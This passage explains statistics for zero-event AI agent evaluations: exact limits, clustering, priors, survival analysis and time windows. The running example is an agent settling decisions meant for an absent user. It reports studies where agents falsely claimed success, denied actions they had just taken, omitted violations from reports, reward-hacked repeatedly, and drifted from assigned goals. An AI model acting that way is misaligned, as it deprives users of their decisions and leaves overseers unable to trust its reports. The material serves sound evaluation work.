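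Rule-based checks can also miss faults that their rules don't cover. Mohammadi's rule checker caught all 200 faults of the four kinds its rules covered and none of the 100 faults of two other kinds. Checking only the system's final state is weaker still. Im cites a study of airline agents in which 8 to 17 percent of the actions that changed data broke policy even though the final state was correct. Neither method would detect the invented team's agent deciding to keep the old folder, because that decision would appear only in the agent's written report.

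The agent's report is therefore worth reading for extra events, but a report that mentions none is poor evidence that none occurred. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that agents claimed success in 45 to 48 percent of their failures on airline and retail tasks. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested banking agents and found 287 episodes with a violation. In 26 percent of them, two model judges agreed that the agent had denied the action it had just carried out. Typically it processed a withdrawal after the deadline and then told the customer that the deadline had passed. Lee and colleagues, whose agents often left violations out of their final reports, ignore those reports and score from tool logs and the state of the server.

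Shin goes further and claims to prove that no reader, human or machine, can tell from text alone whether an AI followed a procedure. Consistent with this, nine people who read only the assistants' answers agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict. The claim is true where the text would be identical either way, as with Mohammadi's unchanged replies, but it is too strong in general. Simple word-counting programs that Advani trained on agents' conversations separated false claims of success from true ones much better than any model judge did.

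Human readers miss events too. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. One flagged 15 and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common, and 7 of the 8 disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked. If the invented team relies on human reading for events that leave no trace in the logs, it should have two people read each log and follow up anything that either of them flags. The same two people should also score the planted events, so that the measured sensitivity describes the method that produced the zero count.

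## Calculating the highest rate that fits zero events

The invented team started its correction for missed events from an upper limit of 1.487 percent. This is the true rate of auto-resolution at which a test of 200 decisions would have only a 5 percent chance of producing no events. The calculation assumes that scorers catch every event, so a team whose scorers miss some still has to apply the correction afterwards.

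### From a zero to an upper limit

Suppose that every pending decision has the same probability *p* of ending in an auto-resolution, and that the decisions don't affect each other. One decision then stays pending with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* decisions stay pending with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent with a rate of 1 percent, for example, would get through 200 decisions without an event in 13 tests out of 100. By convention, testers draw the line at the rate that would produce a zero 5 percent of the time:

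(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This gives 1.49 percent for 200 decisions and 7.2 percent for 40 runs. Statisticians call the result the exact or Clopper–Pearson limit.

The limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. This approximation gives 1.5 percent for 200 decisions and 7.5 percent for 40 runs. It is always too high, slightly at *n* = 30 (10 percent instead of 9.5) and badly at *n* = 3 (100 percent instead of 63).

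Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Radiologists' usual contrast agent, a substance that makes scans easier to read, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients and no reactions. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is 12 times the known risk of the old one. The report gives little reason to switch, because 167 patients given the old agent would also have no reactions more than three times in four.

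Twelve years later, keyhole surgery was growing rapidly, and some surgeons claimed series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded readers to apply the 3/*n* rule to any such claim based on more than 30 patients.

For faults that the team counts by the hour, such as dropped connections, the calculation uses time instead of decisions. If events occur at a steady rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), by the Poisson distribution. Setting this to 0.05 gives λ*T* = 2.996, so the upper limit on the rate is 3.0/*T*. For the team's 240 agent-hours, that is 0.0125 events per hour, or one event every 80 hours.

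The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference work for physicists, lists the numerators for other counts, including 4.74 for one event. If the team's scorers decided that a single disputed log did show an event, the limit would rise from one event in 80 hours to one in 51. The assumption of a steady rate also matters, because the team reached 240 hours by adding up 40 six-hour runs, and nobody has watched a single run for 80 hours.

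### Formulas and software that give a different answer

The usual formula for error bars fails when no events are observed. It estimates uncertainty from the spread of the data, and 200 identical zeros have no spread, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) criticises this formula, which several papers recommend for testing language models. In the paper's simulations, the formula's 95 percent intervals were too narrow even with 100 questions, containing the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, has the same problem at zero because every sample drawn from 200 zeros is also all zeros.

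Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary. This advice is reasonable for ordinary scores but less so for a count of zero. The one-sided 95 percent Wilson limit for 0 events in 200 is 1.33 percent, and an agent with that rate would produce zero events in nearly 7 percent of tests of that size, rather than the intended 5 percent. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) state in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that, among the popular non-Bayesian methods, only the exact one-sided limit leads to the rule of three.

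The 95 percent interval from a statistics program is normally two-sided, with an error allowance of 2.5 percent at each end. For 0 of 200, its upper end is 1.83 percent, while the one-sided limit is 1.49 percent. Both are legitimate, so two teams with identical records could publish different limits, and readers may not know why unless the teams say which kind they used.

### What 95 percent confidence means

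The 95 percent describes the method. If many teams calculated their limits this way, whatever their counts, at least 95 percent of those limits would be at or above the true rate. The Particle Data Group points out that such a probability has no meaning for one particular interval, so 95 percent is not the probability that the invented agent's true rate is below 1.49 percent.

The team therefore can't say that there is a 95 percent chance that its agent's rate is below 1.49 percent. If a company tested 1,000 agents that each settle 3 percent of their pending decisions, about two would record zero by luck and receive a limit of 1.49 percent, which would be wrong. The method would still meet its 95 percent standard, because nearly all of the other 998 agents would receive limits above 3 percent. Someone who saw only the reports with a zero couldn't tell that their limits were wrong.

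The 1.49 percent limit is not an estimate of the rate, because an agent that never settles a decision fits the team's record better than one with a rate of 1.49 percent. The confidence level accounts only for chance in the sample. If the laboratory's network was steadier than the customers' networks, the true rate in use could be far above 1.49 percent, and using a 99 percent confidence level would not correct for that difference.

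### Three correct limits from one record

The team now has three upper limits from the same 40 runs.

| Unit | Amount watched | Upper limit | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 40 | 7.2% per run | One six-hour run in 14 |
| Decisions, if independent | 200 | 1.49% per decision | One decision in 67 |
| Agent-hours, at a steady rate | 240 | 0.0125 per hour | One event in 80 hours |

"One run in 14" and "one event in 80 hours" describe the same agent, although the first sounds alarming and the second fairly safe. If the agent auto-resolves 1.49 percent of its decisions and meets five independent decisions per run, 7.2 percent of its runs will contain at least one auto-resolution. The result is the same if it produces 0.0125 auto-resolutions per hour and each run lasts six hours. The limits differ only in whether they are stated per run, per decision or per hour.

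The three limits agree only as long as their assumptions hold. The limit per run requires the 40 runs to be independent. The limit per decision also requires the five decisions within a run to be independent, and the limit per hour requires a steady rate. A team that doubts the last two assumptions can use the limit per run for everything. Every auto-resolution happens in some run, so the average rate per decision can't be higher than the share of runs with at least one event. This makes 7.2 percent a valid limit per decision even if the decisions within a run are dependent, though it is probably very cautious.

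Sometimes even a run is too small a unit to count as a trial. Kaur considers an expert who sends a model a hundred probes and adapts each one to the previous reply. Kaur counts these as one trial because the probes depend on each other. A second trial would mean starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. With zero events in one trial, the exact upper limit on the event rate is 95 percent.

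### Decisions that share a run

The five decisions in each of the invented team's runs share a network connection, a log of earlier steps, and any conclusions the model has drawn about its absent user. A model that has just answered one question itself may well answer the next one too. Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, the share of total variation that lies between runs rather than within them. At ρ = 0, two decisions from the same run are no more alike than two from different runs, and at ρ = 1, all five decisions in a run always have the same outcome.

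Kish's design effect, which survey researchers have used since the 1960s, converts this correlation into a loss of information. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. With *m* decisions per run, the design effect is

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 200 decisions carry about as much information as 91 independent ones. Putting 91 into the exact formula gives a rough upper limit of 3.2 percent, about twice the original figure.

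A correlation of 0.3 would not be unusual. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines whom language models name in their answers, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as about 407 independent ones. Repeated judgments of a single item can be much more strongly correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, which made ten ratings equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. By this measure, the observations in a cluster can't be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent ones, however many there are. If ρ is 0.3 and each of the invented team's runs contained 500 decisions, a run would count as 3.3 independent decisions.

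Ignoring clusters can make confidence intervals much less reliable than their stated level. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) drew sets of 100 mathematics questions from fewer and fewer templates. With one question per template, the ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score 99 percent of the time. With ten questions from each of ten templates, the intervals looked no wider but contained the true score only 54 percent of the time.

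### Where the correlation comes from, and why the correction is rough

A team can't estimate the correlation ρ from a record of zeros. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the dependence from how far scores in the same cluster deviate together from the average. This works well when there are events, but when every score is zero, no score deviates from the average and the clustered error is also zero. The team has to get ρ from another source, such as an earlier version of the agent that did settle decisions, or a positive control with a model known to do so. If it has neither, it can show the limit for several values of ρ.

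Even with a good value for ρ, the figure of 3.2 percent is only a heuristic. The design effect describes how much more an average varies from test to test when trials are correlated, but a null result depends on the chance that a run contains no events. Two kinds of dependence with the same correlation can give different values for that chance. Kaur adds that the exact formula needs a whole number of independent trials, while an effective sample size is generally a fraction (here 90.9).

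Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each run has its own rate of auto-resolution, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. The average rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*) and the correlation is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). The chance that a run of five decisions has no events is the product of the five fractions (*b* + *i*)/(*a* + *b* + *i*) for *i* from 0 to 4. With the correlation fixed at 0.3, the team finds that 40 runs would all be free of events 5 percent of the time if the average rate were 2.4 percent.

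The table compares this with other assumptions. In the "shared fate" row, all five decisions share one outcome in 30 percent of runs and are independent in the rest, which also makes the correlation 0.3.

| Assumption about the five decisions in a run | Upper limit per decision |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1.5% |
| Correlation 0.3, shared fate in some runs | 2.0% |
| Correlation 0.3, beta-binomial | 2.4% |
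| Correlation 0.3, design effect | 3.2% |
| Always the same outcome | 7.2% |

For a correlation of 0.3, the design effect gives the highest of the three figures. That figure is close to the worst case, since no pattern of dependence with that correlation can raise the limit above about 3.3 percent. The limit depends more on the choice of ρ than on the choice of model. The design effect is therefore a sensible default for a null result, as long as the team presents it as a rough correction and not as exact.

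Bowyer and colleagues' clustered model shows how much ρ matters. It is a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial that treats the correlation as unknown. In their simulations, it was the only method that gave correct intervals for clustered questions at every sample size. For the invented record, it gives an upper limit of just under 5 percent. Its default prior favours strong correlation, with a median ρ near 0.6, and a record of zeros does little to change that.

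### Claude 2 and the 328 prompts

Kaur found a related problem in a safety result from the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts and reported that four responses were judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Gizmodo likewise reported four harmful responses in more than 300 cases.

Four of 328 prompts is a valid result for the rate per prompt, with an exact two-sided 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But according to the same passage of the model card, Anthropic sampled five responses to every prompt, so the evaluation scored 1,640 responses. Users would want to know the rate per response, since responses are what they receive. Kaur concludes that nobody can calculate that rate from the card because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

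If a prompt counted as a case whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the four cases included between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or roughly 0.24 to 1.2 percent of the 1,640 responses. The card also notes that about half of the sampled responses were affected in one of the four cases. Harmful responses were therefore correlated within a prompt, and dividing 4 by 1,640 would give too low a figure.

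If the count had been zero, it would have been even more tempting to count responses instead of prompts, because zero in 328 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.91 percent, while zero in 1,640 responses gives 0.18 percent. The lower figure is valid only if the five responses to each prompt are independent, which the half-affected case makes hard to believe. Kaur asks laboratories to state the unit of analysis and either the correlation or the effective sample size, but almost none do.

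### Bayesian limits

The team needs a prior to say how probable it is that the agent's rate is below some value. A prior is a distribution describing what the team believed about the rate before the test, and the test results then update it. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After zero events in 200 decisions, it gives a 95 percent upper limit of 1.48 percent, almost identical to the exact limit of 1.49 percent. With this prior, the team can say there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below that limit, which it couldn't say from the confidence level. For rates per hour, the Particle Data Group notes that a uniform prior gives exactly the same limit as the non-Bayesian method.

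The statement depends on the choice of prior. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 100 percent. It gives a 6 percent chance to rates below 1 percent, while the uniform prior gives them a 1 percent chance. After a test with zero events, the Jeffreys upper limit is about 1.92/*n*, or 0.96 percent for the invented team. More data usually brings the results from two priors closer together, but with zero events the uniform prior's limit stays about 1.6 times the Jeffreys limit however long the test runs, because both are roughly proportional to 1/*n*.

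Winkler and colleagues argue that neither prior is neutral, because under each there is a 50 percent chance that the rate is above 50 percent. Nobody believes that about a contrast agent, or about a coding agent nearly ready for release. They prefer a prior based on existing knowledge. For the new contrast agent, they start from the old agent's risk of 0.15 percent and assume a 95 percent chance that the new risk is below 0.75 percent. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper limit is 0.11 percent, compared with 1.8 percent from the rule of three.

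Most of that improvement comes from the prior rather than the 167 patients. The method is right if the new agent probably resembles the old one. That is risky to assume for software, because an update that adds a timer can make a harness that never answered for the user start doing so every time. The people choosing the prior also often want to release the product. The Particle Data Group recommends first reporting an interval that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, then drawing conclusions with a stated prior. A team following this advice would report the 1.49 percent first, then the conclusions based on the prior, which readers could dispute.

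### A lump of belief at exactly zero

All of these priors assume that the rate is above zero. An engineer who has read the harness's code might think there is a 50 percent chance that auto-resolution is impossible. That engineer's prior would put 50 percent probability on a rate of exactly zero and spread the other 50 percent over the possible rates above zero.

How the lump responds to a clean test depends almost entirely on how the engineer spreads the other half.

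| If auto-resolution is possible, the rate is equally likely to be anywhere from | Belief that it is impossible, after 0 in 200 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 99.5% |
| 0 to 1% | 70% |
| 0 to 0.1% | 52% |

The 95 percent upper limit in the first row is exactly zero because the alternative was easy to rule out. It spreads the rate evenly up to 100 percent, so it mostly consists of agents that settle a large share of their decisions, and any small test would have caught those. The result is therefore weaker evidence of impossibility than it looks. For the rare faults in the last row, the same 200 decisions barely change what the engineer believed before the test.

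The data shift the odds between the two hypotheses by the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of how well each one predicted the data. It is 201 in the first row, 2.3 in the second and 1.1 in the third. The Particle Data Group warns that the width of a flat prior hardly matters when estimating a rate, provided it is wide enough, but matters a great deal when only one of two competing hypotheses uses that prior. Anyone who reports a high probability that an event is impossible therefore has to publish the alternative they tested it against.

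### When the choice of limit matters

For many purposes, the choice between the exact limit, the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior doesn't change the conclusion. With any of the three, the team can conclude that the rate is below 5 percent, but the test was too small to show that it is below 0.1 percent.

The choice of method matters when the release threshold falls between the limits the methods give. If the rule is "below 1 percent", the invented agent passes under the Jeffreys prior and fails under the other two methods. The exact limit is the better basis here, because an agent with a true rate of 0.96 percent would produce zero events in about one test in seven. A team that switched to the Jeffreys prior after seeing the result would be choosing whether the agent passes.

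It also matters when the limit is used in a further calculation. Winkler and colleagues describe Casey, a co-author's newborn daughter, who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. To work out how likely she was to have it, her father needed the test's false-positive rate, but there had been no false positives among the earlier babies. A rate of zero would have made the diagnosis certain. The rule of three's upper limit made it less than 2 percent likely, and the average of a carefully chosen posterior made it 5.3 percent likely.

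The supposedly cautious upper limit on the false-alarm rate was the riskiest number to use for Casey, because it made a real illness look improbable. An AI team would have the same problem the first time a log checker with no recorded false alarms reported an auto-resolution. If the team used the highest false-alarm rate consistent with that record, it could wrongly dismiss a real event. For calculations like this, Winkler and colleagues recommend using the whole distribution of possible rates, or its average where the calculation needs a single probability, instead of the 95 percent limit.

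### Zero events on each of 20 behaviours

Testers usually look for more than one behaviour. Anthropic, for example, had an AI model review about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including lying to the user and flattery. Each behaviour has its own count from the same sessions, and some counts may be zero.

Suppose the invented team's scorers check the 200 decisions for 20 behaviours, and the team plans to print a 95 percent limit beside every behaviour with a count of zero. Each limit has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong. In the worst case, where every true rate is just above 1.49 percent and the behaviours are independent, the chance that at least one printed limit is wrong is 64 percent.

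The simplest remedy is to split the error allowance, as with the limits on the recorded rate and on detection sensitivity. Dividing the 5 percent by 20 means calculating each limit at 99.75 percent confidence. This raises the numerator from 3.0 to 6.0, so each limit is about 6/*n*, or 3.0 percent for 200 decisions. All 20 limits then hold together with at least 95 percent confidence, even if the behaviours are related. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) uses the same step, called a union bound, to make its limits hold for every hypothesis that a learning agent is considering.

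The numerator grows slowly with the number of behaviours, from 5.1 for eight to 7.6 for a hundred. If one of Anthropic's eight behaviours never appeared in the 4,100 sessions, its upper limit would be 0.07 percent of sessions when considered on its own and 0.12 percent when considered as one of eight, assuming the reviewer misses nothing.

The 6/*n* limit lets the team make a claim about each behaviour regardless of the results for the other 19. The team can get a lower limit if it commits beforehand to one claim about all 20. It defines the event as "any of the 20 behaviours", and zero events then give a limit of 1.49 percent on their combined rate. No behaviour can be more common than all 20 combined, so the limit also applies to each one. But a single occurrence of any behaviour would raise the limit for all 20.

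### Repeating the test until it is clean

Suppose the first batch of 200 decisions contains an auto-resolution. The team blames a glitch and runs more batches until one contains no auto-resolutions, then reports that result with an upper limit of 1.49 percent.

An agent with a true rate of 1.49 percent has a 5 percent chance of a clean batch. With five attempts, its chance of at least one clean batch is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. For an agent with a rate of 1 percent, the chance is 13 percent with a single batch and 51 percent with five attempts. The reported limit no longer has 95 percent confidence, even though the report's arithmetic is correct and the last batch was clean.

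The earlier batches belong in the count. If the first four contained one event each and the fifth none, the total is 4 events in 1,000 decisions. The Particle Data Group's numerator for four events is 9.15, so the upper limit is roughly 0.9 percent. This is lower than the 1.49 percent from the fifth batch alone because the team has watched five times as many decisions. But the combined result isn't a null result, and the team now knows that its agent makes decisions that belong to a human.

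If the team finds the cause of an event and fixes it, the earlier batches describe a different agent and the count can start again. But almost any change can pass for a repair. Rewording an instruction and rerunning the test may have fixed the fault, or it may only have given the team another chance at a clean batch. A team that expects to need several attempts can allow for them in advance by dividing the 5 percent among them. With up to five attempts, a clean batch of 200 supports a limit of 2.3 percent.

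Selective reporting can happen without anyone intending it. If five groups in a company each test the same agent on 200 decisions and only the group with the clean result writes a report, readers see 200 decisions and have no reason to ask about the other 800.

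## What a fixed window leaves unknown about later hours

The upper limits calculated so far apply to six-hour runs, because the invented team stopped watching at that point. Its users might start an agent on Friday evening and come back on Monday evening, 72 hours later. The last 66 of those hours are the untested horizon, the running time beyond the longest observed run.

### Censored runs and survival curves

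All 40 of the team's runs are censored, so each shows only that the waiting time is at least six hours. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, have the same problem when they predict how many steps an agent will need to complete a task, because some runs stop before the agent succeeds. Counting every cut-off run as a failed prediction makes the predictions too cautious, while ignoring the failures hidden by the cut-off makes them not cautious enough.

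Medical statisticians developed survival analysis for data like these, since many patients are still alive when a trial ends. The survival curve, S(*t*), gives the share of runs that have had no event by time *t*. The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs at time *t* among runs that have not had it yet. Adding up the hazard from the start of the run to time *t* gives the cumulative hazard, H(*t*), and S(*t*) = e^(−H(*t*)). With a steady hazard of 0.01 per hour, the cumulative hazard after six hours is 0.06, and about 94 percent of runs have had no event.

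The Kaplan–Meier method is the usual way to estimate the survival curve from censored data. Whenever an event occurs, the method lowers the curve in proportion to the share of runs still under observation that had the event. For the invented team, the curve stays at 100 percent for six hours and then ends, because no runs are left to observe.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used this method on a test with many events. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or keep waiting for a larger one. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, the agent took the small reward at the first step in 6.2 percent of runs and at some point in 17.6 percent. In the other 82.4 percent, the agent was still waiting at step 20, so those runs are censored. After the first step, the hazard averaged about 0.7 percent per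 step. Someone who saw only the first step and assumed a constant hazard would have predicted that agents would take the small reward in 72 percent of runs by step 20.

The agents' stated reasons for giving up also changed over time. Among agents that gave up in the first six steps, 43 percent cited an impulse or craving. Among those that gave up in the last six, 16 percent did, and 62 percent cited either fatigue or costs and benefits. Stated reasons are weak evidence of causes, but the shift suggests that giving up late may have different causes from giving up early.

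Survival methods normally assume that observation ends for reasons unrelated to the event. A fixed stop at six hours meets this assumption. The assumption fails if an engineer shuts down a run because the agent has started working around an unanswered question, since this cuts short the runs in which an event was most likely.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) argues that the statistical methods are ready to use in agent tests. But these methods require a record of every attempt and its outcome, which evaluations seldom keep.

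For each run, testers should therefore save when observation started and ended, why it ended, and when any event occurred.

### Equal exposure, different questions

A team could collect 240 agent-hours from 240 one-hour runs or from a single 240-hour run. If no events occur and the hazard is constant, both give the same Poisson upper limit of 0.0125 events per hour.

Without the assumption of a steady hazard, the two tests measure different things. The 240 short runs put an upper bound of 1.2 percent on the chance of an event in the first hour, but they provide no data about the second hour. The long run shows that the agent can go ten days without an event, but a single trial can't put the upper bound on the chance of an event within ten days below 95 percent.

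### From 6 hours to 72

The hypothetical team's 40 clean runs limit the cumulative hazard over six hours to at most 3.0/40, or 0.075, which is equivalent to the 7.2 percent limit per run. By itself, this gives no limit for 72 hours. The results are equally consistent with a hazard that drops to zero after the sixth hour and with a timer that triggers the event in every run during the seventh.

To extrapolate, the team has to assume how the hazard changes. A common choice is the Weibull model, in which

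H(*t*) = (*t*/*s*)^*k*

The scale *s* determines how quickly events arrive, and the shape *k* determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard falls if *k* is below 1, stays level if *k* is 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Because 72 hours is 12 times six hours, the cumulative hazard grows by a factor of 12^*k*. For a shape of 0.5, the limit on the cumulative hazard becomes 0.075 × 3.46 = 0.26, which corresponds to a 23 percent chance of an event by 72 hours. For a shape of 1, the limit is 0.90, or 59 percent, and for a shape of 2 it is 10.8, or nearly 100 percent.

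The team can't determine the shape from a record of zeros, because for any shape, a large enough *s* brings the probability of 40 clean runs as close to 1 as one likes. The timing of events would help distinguish the shapes, but no events occurred. Running more six-hour sessions doesn't solve this. After 400 clean runs, the limit for 72 hours would still range from 2.6 percent for a shape of 0.5 to 66 percent for a shape of 2.

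The shape also determines the best way to divide the hours. The table gives the upper limit on the chance of an event by 72 hours for three tests that had the same exposure and no events.

| Test | Falling hazard (*k* = 0.5) | Level hazard (*k* = 1) | Rising hazard (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 runs of 1 hour | 10% | 59% | Nearly 100% |
| 40 runs of 6 hours | 23% | 59% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 run of 240 hours | 81% | 59% | 24% |

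If the hazard falls over time, most of the risk comes at the start, so a test with many separate runs is the most informative. If the hazard rises, a run that survives the late hours is more informative than many runs that end before then.

The team can also avoid assuming a constant hazard by watching some runs for the full 72 hours. Three such runs and four six-hour runs would use the same 240 agent-hours. If none had an event, the upper limit for 72 hours would be 63 percent however the hazard changed over time, barely worse than the 59 percent that relies on the assumption. But the upper limit for six hours would rise from 7.2 to 35 percent, because only seven runs would cover those hours.

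### The 60-second timer in Claude Code

A Weibull curve can't describe a timer, because a timer's hazard is zero until the moment it fires. The question timer that Anthropic added to Claude Code in July 2026 is an example.

Version 2.1.198 added the timer on 1 July. nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026) describes how it worked, based on a developer's comparison of the program's code across versions. When the agent asked a multiple-choice question and nobody replied for 60 seconds, the harness sent the model a message saying that the user might be away and that it should use its best judgment. A countdown appeared only for the last 20 seconds. If the user had answered some parts of a question before leaving, the harness submitted those answers and left the model to guess the rest. A question was therefore resolved automatically only if the timer ran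 out and the model then chose an answer.

The timer did not apply when the agent asked for permission to use a tool or for approval of a plan. A team that tested only permission requests would have correctly found no effect from this timer, even after waiting a week. But nocode.tech points out that some users turn permission requests off or approve commands such as deployment in advance. For them, the agent might have stopped only when it asked a question.

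Anthropic's release notes for 1 and 2 July do not mention the timer. According to nocode.tech, a user reported it on GitHub on 2 July, and the report drew 143 comments. Version 2.1.200 made the timer optional on 3 July. Thariq, the Anthropic developer who maintains the question tool, explained on Hacker News that users had complained about questions unexpectedly blocking long jobs. Internal feedback had been good, but Thariq agreed that the timer should have been optional and in the release notes from the start. Thariq had not designed the question tool as a safety gate, but realised that some users treated it as one.

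Suppose a tester had put 10,000 questions to this version and waited 50 seconds on each. After 139 hours of waiting, the tester would have recorded zero auto-resolutions, for an upper limit of 0.03 percent. That limit is correct for questions left open for 50 seconds, but it is useless for a user who steps away for several minutes, and a million more 50-second waits would not change that. Leaving one question open for two minutes would have revealed the timer.

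A tester can't tell from the version number alone whether the timer is on. Tsukuboshi lists the later setting's possible values as 60 seconds, 5 minutes, 10 minutes and never. The setting works only in a user's personal settings file, so someone who reads the project's shared files won't find it. According to nocode.tech, an environment variable can override it.

Other products have had similar timers. When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks a question, it can set a time limit, after which the software showing the question may answer it. In *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, a software vendor's guide, Mercer (2026) describes 60-second limits and suggests telling the model not to set one. To check that the instruction works, Mercer has users leave a harmless question open for at least 75 seconds. The model can set a limit on one question and not on the next, so a single question staying open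 is weaker evidence that automatic answers are off than it would be with a timer that always runs. Mercer also recommends a small program that removes the limit before the question reaches the screen.

### Timers, expiries, restarts and summaries

Testers can find many of these time-dependent changes by reading the harness's code, settings and release notes. They can then plan runs that continue past each change while the agent still has a decision to make.

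Of the things that could change an agent's behavior after a test window closes, timers are the easiest to find. The documentation of OpenClaw, an agent harness, lists a ten-minute window for approvals inside a longer limit of 15.5 minutes, and a default limit of 30 minutes for some commands. A nine-minute test would end before any of these limits was reached. Testers should also look at what happens after a timer fires. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a Cursor user asks that a chat return to normal, instead of remaining stuck, when a timeout fails to submit a question.

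Logins and access tokens expire too. In July 2026, Anthropic added a warning to Claude Code so that users could sign in again before an expiring login interrupted their background sessions. A laboratory that signs in before every six-hour run may never see a login expire, but a user who leaves an agent running for days might.

Restarts can change the status of a human's decision. Anthropic's notes for the release that made the question timer optional also list a fix for background sessions that stalled, restarted and repeated work the user had cancelled. Some harnesses restart on purpose, and Anthropic's developer guide explains how a program can shut down while a request is waiting and resume later from a saved session. The invented team should stop and resume a few runs with each kind of request open, then check that every request is still unanswered.

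Context summaries are harder to test because their effects can appear much later. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so harnesses replace older parts of a long conversation with a summary. In October 2026, Anthropic added a feature to some versions of Claude Code that summarises idle conversations of more than 200,000 tokens (units of text, often parts of words). The agent may continue from the summary when the user returns.

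*Governance Decay* (2026) found that such summaries can silently drop the rules that an operator has given an agent. Widely shared norms tend to survive, while rules specific to one deployment, such as "Leave the choice of database to me", tend to disappear. A stronger model helps only if its summaries keep the rule. The paper proposes storing such rules separately so that the harness never summarises them, but this works only for rules that can be extracted as a quotation. The invented team can force a summary while its five decisions are open, then give the agent work that depends on the answers.

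Reading the code reveals only the changes that somebody wrote down, which did not include when Cursor's idle connections would drop. Some long real-time runs on an ordinary network are therefore still necessary.

### Whether misbehaviour grows with run length

Even with no timers, the model might behave differently on the third day than in the first hour. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, and most of it measures length in steps, messages or tokens instead of hours.

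In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated investment fund with a fixed goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. In some runs the agent then received messages that favoured profit, while in others it first pursued profit as a temporary step. All four models drifted from their assigned goal to some degree, and they drifted more when the temporary step was longer. But the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Stronger wording in the initial instructions significantly reduced drift in every model.

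*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) used a similar simulation with newer models, which mostly kept to their goal under pressure. But when given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, the models often continued its drift. The content of the history seems to matter as well as its length.

An earlier violation can also make later ones more likely. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents saw a record in which a cheat had been accepted, then moved on to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39 percent. For auto-resolution, this suggests that a first event could make a second more likely in the same session. A test with no events can't measure that effect.

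Persistent memory may add a risk that a fresh start would remove. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) gave agents the same stream of emails with and without memories, and the agents with memories accumulated more safety violations. The comparison does not show that their violation rate rose over time, and the paper presents it as a check on realism, not as causal evidence of growth.

Time spent stuck may matter more than total running time. *Breaking Bad* (2026) studied a pattern of internal activity that appears in models when a task is going badly. In a Qwen model, this state made cheating more likely, and the paper concludes that the risk grows as an agent keeps failing at a difficult task. In GPT-OSS, the same state indicated that a run was failing but not whether it would lead to cheating. Six hours of other work is therefore a poor test of how an agent would behave after six hours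 stuck without an answer it needs.

*Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models' responses moved from a reference over many turns, in rewriting tasks and in simulated customer service. The drift levelled off, and reminders could change the level at which it settled. Even when drift is stable, the hazard can be above zero, and an agent with a constant chance of breaking a rule will eventually break it.

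In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, and a run can exceed 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it suddenly fell into a loop of errors and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with the model's context filling up, so a tester can't predict when one will occur from how much text is in the context.

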